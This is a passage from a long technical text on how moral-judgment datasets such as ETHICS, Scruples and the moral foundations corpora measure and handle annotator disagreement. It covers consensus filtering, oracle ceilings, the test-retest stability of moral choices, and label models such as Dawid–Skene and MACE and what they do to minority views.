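Researchers can also influence agreement by how they select and train annotators. The qualification test for the Moral Integrity Corpus covered the moral foundations and what counts as a rule, and the researchers then gave workers feedback in the trial round. A test like this can remove people who haven't understood the categories without removing anyone for their moral opinions. But the more a test depends on matching other people's moral answers, the more it selects for conventional opinions.

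In the Reddit corpus, two months of training and the discussion of early disagreements probably raised agreement, and so did the choice of coders. Trager and colleagues kept only five of their 27 students, partly for how well they agreed with other people. A different five would probably have produced a lower kappa with the same manual and comments. The chosen five may have understood the theory best, or they may have had similar backgrounds and read comments in similar ways. The agreement figures would look the same in both cases.

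Trager and colleagues, citing the earlier work on the Twitter corpus, warn that trying to maximize agreement can inflate it artificially and suppress the natural variability of moral sentiment. Most of their kappas were low even after this preparation. Rarity accounts for some of that, but the low values still suggest that training didn't simply teach the coders to give identical answers.

### Keeping only the items people agree on

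A team can also raise agreement by removing items. Hendrycks and colleagues had separate workers relabel every item that crowdworkers had written for ETHICS, and the requirement for keeping an item depended on the part of the dataset:

- For everyday morality, justice and duties, five workers relabeled each item, and at least four had to agree.
- For character traits, three workers considered ten candidate traits per scenario, and all three had to agree on a trait for it to stay. One of the ten was the trait the writer had intended, one came from the paired scenario, and eight were random.
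- For pleasantness, seven workers compared neighboring scenarios in a ranked set, and a majority had to agree with every comparison in the set.

The last rule is the loosest, since a set of two scenarios could stay in the dataset even if three of the seven workers thought the ranking was wrong.

For the longer stories from Reddit, the researchers counted the upvotes on every comment that gave a clear verdict and required at least 95% of those votes to agree. These votes aren't independent judgments, because people who upvote a comment have already seen someone else's opinion. The separate set of contested stories contains those where 40% to 60% of the votes agreed. A story on which 75% of voters blamed the author is in neither set, although ordinary moral disagreement often splits this way.

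Hendrycks and colleagues filtered out items that divided annotators because they wanted to test basic knowledge of shared values rather than the handling of ambiguous dilemmas. This aim is sensible because a model that labels kicking a dog as acceptable has made an error, even though people disagree about issues such as capital punishment. A test can reveal that error only if the correct label is beyond dispute. Filtering also removes items that divided people for uninteresting reasons, such as a missing detail or a confusing sentence.

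Takeshita and Rzepka likewise excluded items on which their workers split. They argue that the kappa of 0.18 for the utilitarian part therefore doesn't compromise the quality of the dataset. Their results give this some support. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, matched the labels on 93.4% of a sample of 1,000 utilitarian items, where guessing would give 50%. Such a high score would be very unlikely if workers had agreed on the remaining items mostly by luck. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o can nearly always identify which of two situations makes Japanese people happier, because the workers often disagreed about that and the score leaves out the items that divided them most.

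A filter that relies on a few votes also lets through many contested items. Suppose half of a team's items are clear, meaning 95% of people would give the same answer, and the other half are contested, with people divided 60 to 40. The four-of-five rule keeps about 98% of the clear items. It also keeps about 42% of the contested ones, because at least four of five people drawn from a divided population will often agree by chance. Contested items then make up 30% of the filtered dataset, and about one in five of them are labeled with the minority's answer as if it were the consensus.

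The filter also inflates any agreement figure that the team later calculates from the same votes. In this example, two workers agree on 71% of the items before filtering and 85% after it. A new group of workers would agree on only 79% of the surviving items, because some of the first group's agreement was luck. To measure how reliable its filtered labels are, a team would need to collect new answers.

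Hendrycks and colleagues had 10 workers from India label each short item in the everyday-morality test set. The majority matched the existing label on 93.9% of the items, and the researchers suspect that idioms and other misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches. This is good evidence that most of the labels left after filtering aren't accidents. But the figure compares a majority of ten workers with the consensus of an earlier group, and only on items that had already passed the filter. Two individuals would agree less often, particularly on the items that the researchers removed.

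Filtering also affects the comparison between ordinary and hard test items. After moving the most difficult items to the hard test, Hendrycks and colleagues put the ordinary test items through another round of consensus cleaning. RoBERTa-large's much lower score on the hard items may therefore be partly due to their less reliable labels.

A model that does well on items annotators agree on may still fail to recognize contested ones. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models were less certain about contested Reddit stories than about clear ones. The score is the chance that a model is less certain about a random contested story than about a random clear one, so guessing would score 50%. ALBERT-xxlarge had the highest average accuracy on the ordinary test items of ETHICS, which were filtered for agreement, but it scored only 56% on this test. RoBERTa-large scored 69%. Newer models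 may do better.

Keeping contested items in a dataset helps only if researchers also keep the individual answers or at least the vote counts, as Lourie and colleagues did for Scruples. Trager and colleagues kept comments on which coders disagreed, but counted a category as present if at least half of a comment's coders marked it. A category marked by two of four coders therefore gets the same aggregated label as one marked by all four, and a model trained on these labels would treat both as equally certain.

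### The best score a model could reach

If a test includes contested items, no model can match every label, so a score of 84% might be poor or as good as possible. Researchers often compare such scores with a human's score on the same test, but this sets the standard too low on divisive items. If 80% of people would call an action wrong, two people chosen at random will agree about it 68% of the time, while a model that always answers "wrong" will match a random person 80% of the time. The model will appear to understand morality better than people do, even though it has only learned which answer is more popular.

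Ziems and colleagues trained a model on the severity ratings in the Moral Integrity Corpus. Its predictions correlated with the dataset's labels at 0.59, compared with 0.30 for humans. The model may have done better because it learned from many annotators and could predict the typical rating, while each human annotator uses the scale in their own way.

Lourie and colleagues wanted models to predict how people would divide on a story, but they had no good human score for comparison because such predictions are hard to get from people. They instead used an *oracle*, an imaginary classifier that is given the exact division of the whole population on each item. Even the oracle will sometimes be wrong, because it has no information about which people labeled the item.

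Suppose five workers label each item and the majority answer becomes the label. If the population divides 80 to 20 on an item, an oracle that always gives the more popular answer matches the label 94% of the time. In the remaining cases, the five workers included at least three people from the minority. If the population divides 60 to 40, the oracle matches only 68% of the time. On a test set where half the items divide 95 to 5 and half divide 60 to 40, it would score 84%. No model could be expected to score higher, though a reader might assume that a model with that score had made a moral error on one item in six.

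Nobody knows how the population would divide, and five votes are too few to estimate it well. If researchers treated the observed votes as the true division, the oracle would always pick the observed majority and score 100%, which would be useless as a ceiling. Lourie and colleagues developed a Bayesian method called BEST, which treats the true division as uncertain. When five workers split three to two, the population might be divided 60 to 40 or 80 to 20, or most people might favor the other answer. BEST weights each possibility by how plausible it is given the votes, then averages the oracle's score over all of them. Lourie and colleagues checked the method in three simulation studies, where they could compare the estimate with the oracle's true score.

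More votes give a much better estimate of how the population divides on an item. If the population is split 60 to 40, the split among five workers will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and the split among 50 workers by about 7. The 400 rules in Social Chemistry 101 with 50 labels each are therefore unusually informative, but labeling a whole dataset this way would cost ten times as much as using five workers per item.

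The oracle's score is an upper limit only for models whose sole input is the item. A model that is also given the annotator's identity can score higher, as Ren and colleagues found when they trained models to predict individual annotators' labels on the Twitter corpus.

The ceiling also depends on how carefully people answered. Suppose 95% of attentive workers would call an action wrong, but one worker in five clicks at random. Then only 86% of all answers will be "wrong", and the oracle will match fewer of them. Lourie and colleagues' method would correctly give a lower ceiling, but the estimate would be the same if every worker had read the item and 14% sincerely thought the action was fine.

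## Whether the same person gives the same moral answer twice

The agreement figures so far compare different people, who usually judged each item once. Some of the disagreement may come from people who would have given a different answer a week later. Researchers seldom check for this. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

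### Choosing who gets the kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people on Prolific for a first study and 82 for a second. Participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. In the first study, the patients differed in four features, including past crimes and alcohol consumption. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work after the transplant and weight.

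Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to recognize. They designed three of the six pairs to be easy. In one easy pair, patient A would gain twice as many years as patient B, could work 30 hours a week while B could not work, and was less overweight. Participants chose A 99.7% of the time. In one of the hard pairs, B would gain ten more years than A and could work twice as long, but A had waited two years longer and had an elderly dependent. Participants' choices on that pair split 53% to 47%.

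Boerstler and colleagues define a person's *stability* on a pair as the share of times the person made their more frequent choice. Someone who picked A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. Average stability was about 99% on the easy pairs in both studies. It was 86 to 88% on the three hard pairs in the second study, and 90% on the only pair in the first study that really divided participants. People departed from their usual choice 10 to 14% of the time on these harder pairs, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%. Only five of the 52 people analyzed in the second study were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

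The 53-to-47 split arose because most participants had a preference but preferred different answers, not because everybody was wavering. Stability on that pair was 86%, whereas someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would average about 59%.

The results cover only people who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. These participants were probably more conscientious than the people who dropped out, so ordinary crowdworkers may give less stable answers. A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analyzed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Their average departure rates ranged from 6 to 20% and were higher for pairs that involved more trade-offs.

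Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each person's choices from each session, then had the models predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction about 80% of the time. The figure was about 88% for a simulated participant who followed fixed rules without error, so more than half of the mismatches would have occurred even with perfectly consistent choices. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions, but a person who applied one policy a little erratically would also produce a figure below 88%.

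Models of two different people agreed about 74% of the time, which suggests that people agree with themselves barely more often than with strangers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers trained those models on all of each person's sessions, which made them less noisy than the single-session models.

### Dilemmas, questionnaires and hate speech

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which an agent can cause one person's death to save five others. About a week later, they gave participants the same six dilemmas with the characters' names changed. Participants rated each action from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). About half of the ratings changed. Depending on the dilemma, 8 to 20% of participants crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or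 the reverse, with an average of 14%. Across the six dilemmas, 54% of participants reversed at least once, but few did so on more than two.

Answers to other moral questions seem to be about as stable as answers to these dilemmas, even though the dilemmas are meant to be difficult. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how strongly people endorse each foundation by how far they agree with general moral statements. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies in which the same people took it twice. In one, the correlations between first and second scores ranged from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity. In the other, they ranged from 0.46 for fairness to 0.75 for purity. The correlation for the dilemmas was similar, at 0.66. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas directly with items from this questionnaire and from another one about cooperation,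 and found that all three were about equally stable.

Labeling hate speech is closer to the work of making a dataset. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 bilingual crowdworkers label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again at least two weeks later. The workers repeated their own labels 74.5% of the time, while two different workers agreed 64% of the time.

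People also answer inconsistently when the question isn't a moral one. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 crowdworkers repeated four language tasks after two weeks and matched their own answers 74% of the time. They were about as consistent when judging whether a text is offensive (74%) as when deciding whether one sentence follows from another (73%), which researchers usually treat as an objective question. All of these figures are lower than they would otherwise be because Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues deliberately chose items that had divided earlier annotators. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the expert who labeled the grammar of medieval Latin documents was 99 to 100% consistent on phrases that recurred weeks or months later. People were almost as consistent about the easy kidney pairs, so an item's difficulty seems to matter more than whether it is a moral question.

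### What instability does to agreement

Suppose a person gives their usual answer to an item with probability s each time, independently of what they answered before. Two askings match if the person gives the usual answer both times or the other answer both times, which has probability

s² + (1 − s)²

On the hard kidney pairs, s was about 0.86, so a person's two answers to the same pair should match with probability 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76. This assumes that everyone is equally stable, but in the second study s had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points between people. Averaging the formula over people adds twice the variance, or 2 × 0.14² ≈ 0.04, which raises the probability of a match to about 0.80.

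Both numbers are slightly too high, because Boerstler and colleagues counted whichever answer a person gave more often as their usual one. On this measure, a person who answers by coin toss scores an average of 62% over ten askings and 75% over two, though the true value of s is 50%. The bias is small for people with a clear preference who answer many times, but large in a study with two or three sessions.

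The two 14% figures above measure different things. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer 14% of the time, which by the formula implies that a person's two answers to the same question conflict about 20% of the time. In the dilemma study, the two answers conflicted 14% of the time. Hate speech labels conflicted about 25% of the time.

Two different people who share a usual answer will match with probability 0.76 if each has an s of 0.86. Differences in s between people don't raise this figure, because one person's s doesn't affect the other's. Suppose all annotators would usually call the same half of the items wrong and the other half acceptable. The agreement expected by chance is then 0.5, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.52. Content analysts would reject these labels as unreliable even though no two annotators hold different moral views. This is close to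 a worst case, since items on which everybody shares a view are usually easy, which makes s higher. With an s of 0.99, kappa would be 0.96.

Instability also makes real disagreement look larger. If people's usual answers to an item split 80 to 20, two randomly chosen people would agree 68% of the time if both always gave their usual answers, but 59% of the time if each did so with probability 0.86 (s = 0.86).

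Majority votes are more consistent than individual answers. If five people have the same usual answer and each gives it with probability 0.86, the majority will give it 98% of the time. For the hate speech texts, the majority label stayed the same between rounds on 88% of items, compared with 74.5% for individual labels. The four-of-five rule that Hendrycks and colleagues used for ETHICS is more sensitive to inconsistent answers than a majority vote. With the same five people, it would discard about one in seven items because two or three of them departed from their usual answer.

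Unstable answers are also harder for AI systems to learn. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict participants' choices and found error rates 5 to 16% higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. A team can't just leave out the closely matched pairs of patients that produce unstable answers, because those choices reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another.

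### Carelessness, indecision or a change of mind

A person may answer differently the second time because they weren't paying attention, couldn't decide, or had thought again and changed their mind.

Random clicking explains little of the instability in the kidney studies. If people had clicked at random on a tenth of all pairs, they would have gone against their usual choice on about 5% of the easy pairs, but they did so on about 1% or less. Skimming is harder to rule out. On an easy pair, someone who glances at only one or two features will usually pick the patient most people choose, because most of the features favor that patient, but on a hard pair they could pick either one.

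Response times give some evidence that haste didn't cause the changed answers. On all three hard pairs in the second study, people took longer over the choices that departed from their usual one, with a median of eight seconds compared with six. Excluding quick answers did not make the rest noticeably more stable. Participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time, so few of the changes were slips that they noticed. The researchers had already excluded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check. But eight seconds is a short time to weigh five facts about each of two patients, so the slower answers weren't necessarily careful.

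There is better evidence for indecision. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature, scored the patients with those weights, and treated a small difference in scores as a sign of a difficult choice. Participants changed their answers more often when the scores were close. On the hard pairs, the correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.43. How many features the patients differed on mattered much less, and the patients in one of the easy pairs differed on all five.

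This measure infers difficulty from choices, since nobody asked participants how hard a decision felt. It is also partly circular, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's choices, including those on the repeated pairs. When Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights from only the other pairs, they still found that people's answers were less stable on difficult pairs.

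Indecision can mean feeling torn or being indifferent. A person who considers two patients equally deserving may pick either one on different days without changing their moral view, but in a forced-choice format this looks like instability. Indifference probably isn't the main explanation for reversals on the dilemmas, where participants could choose a midpoint labeled "Neither". Those who reversed moved by an average of 3.6 points on the seven-point scale, more than the two points needed to cross the midpoint.

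A change of mind differs from both because it should last. Asking the question three times can test this. If s stays fixed and a person's first two answers differ, the third will match the second half the time, whatever the value of s. If the person has changed their mind for good, the third answer will match the second every time.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round. The odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times higher for judgments that had already reversed between the first and second, and they conclude that changes did not generally last. But only 12% of all judgments reversed between the second and third rounds. At that rate, the odds ratio implies that roughly a third of the earlier reversals reversed again, whereas a fixed s predicts half. This calculation is rough because the ratio comes from a model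 that adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas, and because some people moved to the midpoint. Still, it suggests that some changes may have lasted.

Their other evidence makes reasoned changes a less likely explanation. Only 16% of participants said that they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for about 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. Open-mindedness didn't predict who reversed. Self-reports are weak evidence, though, since people often don't know why their judgments changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest testing this more directly by giving some participants arguments against their judgments between rounds.

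Changes of mind should also accumulate over time. *Moralized Rationality* reports retest correlations for a questionnaire on whether people see relying on logic and evidence as a moral matter. First and second scores correlated at 0.75 after two months and 0.79 after four, so the longer gap did not lower the correlation. However, questionnaire scores combine many answers, so a person could change their mind on one item without much effect on the total.

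Some changes in a person's answers are hard to interpret even after several sessions. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants' choices came to depend on fewer features. These people may have settled on what they thought mattered, or they may have become tired and found a shortcut. Their choices would look the same either way, so researchers would need to know their reasons to decide whether a dataset should keep the later answers or the earlier ones.

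Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues proposed using annotators' agreement with one another and with their own earlier answers to work out why an item causes disagreement. If people disagree with one another but repeat their own answers, the item probably divides opinion. If they also change their own answers, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators did poor work. To test this, two experts sorted items as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, but these categories had no significant relation to either kind of agreement. The experts often disagreed about the categories too, so the test may have failed because the categories were unreliable.

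High stability doesn't prove careful judgment. An annotator who always picks the patient who has waited longer will give the same answers every time without reading anything else. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, proposes treating unusually stable labels as a sign that a language model produced them. The proposal is based on one expert, who relabeled three Sumerian myths months later and often chose different labels, so it is far too early to use stability as a test for AI labeling.

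### The cost of asking twice

Repeating every item doubles the labeling bill, and dropout raises it further. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people but had 241 left after three rounds and exclusions for failed attention checks, even though they offered a $1.25 bonus on top of $1 per round. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the larger kidney study, only 132 completed all five sessions and passed every attention check.

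Repeating items within one session is cheaper, but people may remember their earlier answers. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators became less consistent as the time between repeats grew, one over minutes to days and the other over a week to a month. In their own study, they waited two weeks. A longer wait gives people more time to genuinely change their minds, so no interval completely isolates carelessness or indecision.

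If a team can collect one more answer per item, asking a new annotator will usually improve the aggregated label more than asking an existing one again, because the new person also adds information about how opinion divides. A team that wants to know how stable its labels are can ask the same annotators to answer a sample of items again. With 400 repeated answers and a true match rate of 80%, the estimated match rate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, or somewhat more if a few people supplied most of the answers. Including some easy items would help show whether people are clicking at random, and asking a third time would help show whether the changes last.

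## Separating mistakes from moral disagreement

Researchers with only one round of labels need another way to tell whether the one worker in five who marked the wallet item "not wrong" made a mistake or holds a different moral view. The two main approaches start from opposite assumptions about her answer.

### One true label or many perspectives

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) assumes that each item has one correct label. Some crowdworkers give quick answers unrelated to the item, for example by always choosing the first option, and several of them together can outvote the workers who read it. Researchers start out knowing neither the correct labels nor which workers to trust. Knowing either would help them infer the other, so they estimate both together. This approach treats disagreement as noise in people's reports of the true label.

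Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argue that an annotator who disagrees is not necessarily wrong. They accept that people make mistakes, but say that annotators can also disagree because an item is ambiguous or belongs to several categories at once. This applies even to tasks that sound objective, such as grading ovarian cancer slides, for which they cite a kappa of 0.25.

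Their position, *perspectivism*, has a weak and a strong version. Weak perspectivists collect many people's answers but may combine them into one label, usually by vote. By that definition, ETHICS is weakly perspectivist. Strong perspectivists keep all the answers when they train and test a model. The simplest way is to include each item once per answer, so the wallet item would appear in the training data four times as "wrong" and once as "not wrong".

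Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, write that researchers often confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but this doesn't make her prejudiced. If a comment insults a group she belongs to, she may understand the comment better than the other annotators, and the average answer may be the prejudiced one.

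Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers can still reject the single-label approach. The "true label" its methods estimate is the answer that the more consistent annotators converge on, and those annotators could all be morally mistaken.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known method for estimating true labels comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual doctors made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true facts. Applied to moral labels, their procedure works like this:

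1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates, with a separate rate for each true label. One annotator may often miss purity where it is present but rarely mark it where it is absent.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more influence to annotators with low error rates. Each item now gets a probability for each label instead of a single guess.
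4. Recalculate the error rates from these probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a numerical example of step 3, which can be retold with purity. Suppose purity is present in 20% of texts. Annotators A and B mark a text as purity, and annotator C does not. The current estimates of their habits are:

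| Annotator | Marks purity when it is present | Marks purity when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 20% |

For each possible true label, the model multiplies its overall frequency by the probability that each annotator would have answered as they did:

- purity present: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- purity absent: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability that purity is present is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three annotators marked it. The probability is low because A and B often mark purity where there is none, and C, who did not mark it, seldom misses it.

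The model has clear advantages over a majority vote when a question has a right answer. It can use answers from an annotator who is too strict or too lenient, because it estimates the errors in each direction separately. If an annotator marks purity in 90% of texts whether or not it is present, her answers don't affect the estimated labels, since they are equally probable under both labels. Passonneau and Carpenter tested the model on crowdworkers' judgments of which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 answers per item. Most of the estimated labels had high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much as conventional annotation.

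### MACE

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a simpler method from Hovy and colleagues, assumes that each annotator tries on some proportion of items, θ, and always gives the true label when trying. On the remaining items, the annotator guesses without considering the content, perhaps by tossing a coin or always choosing "not wrong". An annotator who tries on 60% of yes-or-no items and tosses a coin on the rest will label 80% of all the items correctly on average (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8).

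MACE assumes that workers who try always get the right answer. Hovy and colleagues admit that real workers don't, but they made the assumption to focus the model on detecting answers unrelated to the true label. On three language tasks that experts had already labeled, the better version of MACE's trustworthiness estimates correlated with workers' actual accuracy at 0.90 or more. Workers' average kappa with one another correlated with accuracy at between 0.13 and 0.80. The labels themselves improved less, with accuracy rising from 90% under majority voting to 93% on one task and from 93% to 94% on another, and staying at 99% on the third.

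### What these models do to a minority view

None of the three tasks involved moral judgment. On moral items, both models can misclassify an attentive annotator with unusual opinions as unreliable.

Suppose that "wrong" and "not wrong" are equally common and that an annotator is equally accurate on both, with accuracy a. If she answers "wrong", the probability of that answer is a if "wrong" is the true label and 1 − a if it isn't. Her answer therefore multiplies the odds of "wrong" by a / (1 − a). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the Dawid–Skene model becomes a vote in which each annotator has the weight

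ln(a / (1 − a))

Estimated accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give weights of 2.20, 0.41 and −0.85. An annotator at 0.9 outvotes five annotators at 0.6. The negative weight means that the model counts a "not wrong" from the annotator at 0.3 as evidence for "wrong". If only the annotators at 0.6 and 0.3 judge an item and both answer "not wrong", the model gives "wrong" a probability of 61%.

"Accuracy" here means only how often an annotator matches the labels that the model has estimated from everybody's answers. Suppose nearly everyone agrees on half the items in a dataset, and a minority opposes the majority on the other half. A careful member of the minority might match the estimated label on 95% of the agreed items and 5% of the contested ones. Her accuracy is then 0.5, the same as for someone who tosses a coin, so the model gives her votes zero weight, even on the items where she agrees with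 everyone else. If three-quarters of the items are contested, her accuracy falls to about 0.28 and the model reverses her votes, which would make sense if she had mixed up the two buttons.

Repeating the steps can make this worse. Once the model discounts the minority, its estimated labels move closer to the majority's answers, so the majority's estimated accuracy rises and the minority's falls. The model also assumes that annotators err independently. If three members of a religious minority give the same unusual answer, the model treats their answers as three separate mistakes rather than a shared belief.

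MACE can't reverse an annotator's votes because θ can't go below zero. It would instead treat the minority annotator as guessing on every item.

Some datasets, such as ETHICS, aim to record widely shared judgments. An annotator who often disagrees with the majority is a poor guide to those judgments, whatever her reasons, so it is reasonable for these models to give her labels less weight. But her disagreement doesn't justify describing her as careless, removing her from the project or refusing to pay her.

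Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often such methods remove the wrong people. They needed datasets that still included the answers of known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people, 19 of whom the dataset's makers had identified as spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork. The researchers ranked people by MACE score, by average kappa, and by CrowdTruth, another measure based on agreement, then removed those with the lowest scores.

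On the crowdwork survey, no method classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine. On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa did better than that baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and worked best when they removed 2 to 4%. When they removed more than about 5%, all the methods moved the average answers away from those of the genuine annotators, often because they removed people who disagreed.

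The methods failed partly because they rely on spammers answering erratically. Most of the spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always picks the most common answer will agree with other people more often than a thoughtful person with unusual views will. Neither dataset contains moral verdicts, and the original teams may have misidentified some spammers. Still, researchers have little reason to expect better results on moral items, where sincere disagreement is at least as common.

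### Noise audits

Researchers can also remove individual items or answers rather than annotators. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of choosing what to remove.

Their first measure, *entropy*, shows how mixed an item's labels are:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of an item's labels that went to each category. If four annotators all choose care, the entropy is 0. If two choose care and two choose fairness, it is 0.69, and if all four choose different categories, it is 1.39. The researchers removed the items with the highest entropy.

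Entropy can be high even when annotators agree. In the Twitter corpus, annotators could choose several categories for one tweet. If all four mark both care and fairness, they agree completely, but the entropy is 0.69, the same as for the two-to-two split. Mokhberian and colleagues cite a tweet about Freddie Gray, who died after police arrested him in Baltimore. Its labels included harm, cheating and betrayal, and the researchers say the tweet expresses several moral concerns.

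The second measure, the *silhouette coefficient*, evaluates each label by comparing texts. A language model converts every text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For a comment labeled purity, the researchers calculate its average distance to the other purity texts (a) and its average distance to the texts in the nearest other category (b). The coefficient is

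(b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 1.0 and b is 0.8, the result is −0.2, so the comment is more like the texts in another category. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring labels and kept any other labels on the same text.

This measure can catch mistakes that entropy misses, such as an odd label on a text that only one person coded. But it depends only on the text and the label, so two annotators who give a text the same label get the same score. If all the annotators agree that an environmentalist who calls a river defiled is appealing to purity, their labels could still score badly because most other purity comments are about sex or religion. Filtering by this score would then remove correct labels.

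Mokhberian and colleagues applied both measures to the Twitter and Reddit corpora and to a corpus of news articles, then trained RoBERTa to predict the majority label. Removing labels with low silhouette scores improved the results on all three corpora. Removing items with high entropy helped on Twitter, barely helped on Reddit and did not help on the news articles. In the news corpus, each annotator had looked for only one foundation per article, so many passages had zero entropy only because a single person had labeled them.

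These results don't show that the models learned more from cleaner data, because the researchers filtered each corpus before splitting it into training and test sets, so filtering also made the test easier. Suppose a model is right on 90% of clear items and 60% of contested ones, and a fifth of the items are contested. It scores 84% on the full test set and 90% once the contested items are removed, without learning anything new.

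The researchers compared their filters with removing the same amount of data at random. This rules out dataset size as an explanation for the results, but filtering also made the test easier, which could still explain them. The silhouette results have another problem, because one language model picked out labels that didn't fit the wording and another then predicted labels from the wording. A fairer experiment would filter only the training set and test every model on the same unfiltered items.

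### Learning how each annotator answers

Researchers can train a model to predict unusual labels instead of removing them. Ren and colleagues did this with the 23 annotators of the Twitter corpus. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, to score three options for a foundation in each tweet: the virtue is present, the vice is present, or neither is. They then added an *annotator layer*, which adjusts the scores for each annotator.

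In the simpler version, the layer adds three numbers for each annotator, one per option. If an annotator rarely marks anything as moral, the layer raises the score for "neither" on every tweet she reads. In the more flexible version, each annotator has 768 weights that determine how features of the tweet affect the scores, so the layer can learn that one person reacts to insults and another to mentions of the police.

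Ren and colleagues measured performance with *macro F1*, using tweets that the model hadn't seen in training. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most cases of a category and is usually right when it reports one. Macro F1 averages the scores of all the categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones. On individual annotators' labels, it was 62.6 for BERT alone, 66.8 with the simpler layer and 72.8 with the flexible one. The flexible layer improved the F1 score for purity from 56.3 to 72.9, but for care only from 67.4 to 75.1.

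This is good evidence that much of the disagreement in the corpus isn't random. If annotators differed only through occasional slips, knowing who was answering wouldn't help predict the label. Ren and colleagues conclude that the layer captures people's moral perspectives.

The flexible layer may capture annotators' labeling habits instead of their moral views. An annotator who clicks "neither" on nearly every tweet to finish sooner is very predictable, and so is one who marks purity whenever she sees the word "disgusting". The layer could learn the second habit as easily as a sincere concern with purity. Only an annotator who clicks at random would give it little to learn.

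Ren and colleagues tested the simpler layer by replacing its learned numbers with plain statistics on how often each annotator used each label, and the model did about equally well. The learned numbers differed from those statistics in size, so the researchers argue that the layer captures something more. But the model needs only those statistics to get the layer's 4.2-point gain. Someone might use the purity label more often because they care about purity or because they read the manual loosely. The researchers didn't run the same check on the flexible layer, which accounts for the other six points.

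Comparing the weights in the layer with the annotators' own values would be more informative. The annotators filled in a moral foundations questionnaire for the corpus, but Ren and colleagues did not have access to the answers. If annotators with similar scores also had similar weights, that would support the moral interpretation. Carelessness would be a better explanation if the weights instead varied with how fast people worked.

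The model is also hard to use outside the corpus, because none of the 23 annotators is there to label new texts. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23, the flexible version matched the aggregated labels much less well than ordinary BERT. They attribute this to how the corpus was divided, since the model had to predict people's answers to kinds of tweets those people had never labeled.

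### Asking annotators for reasons

An annotator's reasons can show directly whether she made a mistake. If the worker who marked the wallet item "not wrong" explains that it was only a penny, she confused the item with the other version of the scenario. If she explains that cash on a public street belongs to whoever finds it, she understood the item and disagrees with the majority.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a two-round procedure. First, four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers count a label as an error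 if none of the annotators who chose it still accepts their own explanation.

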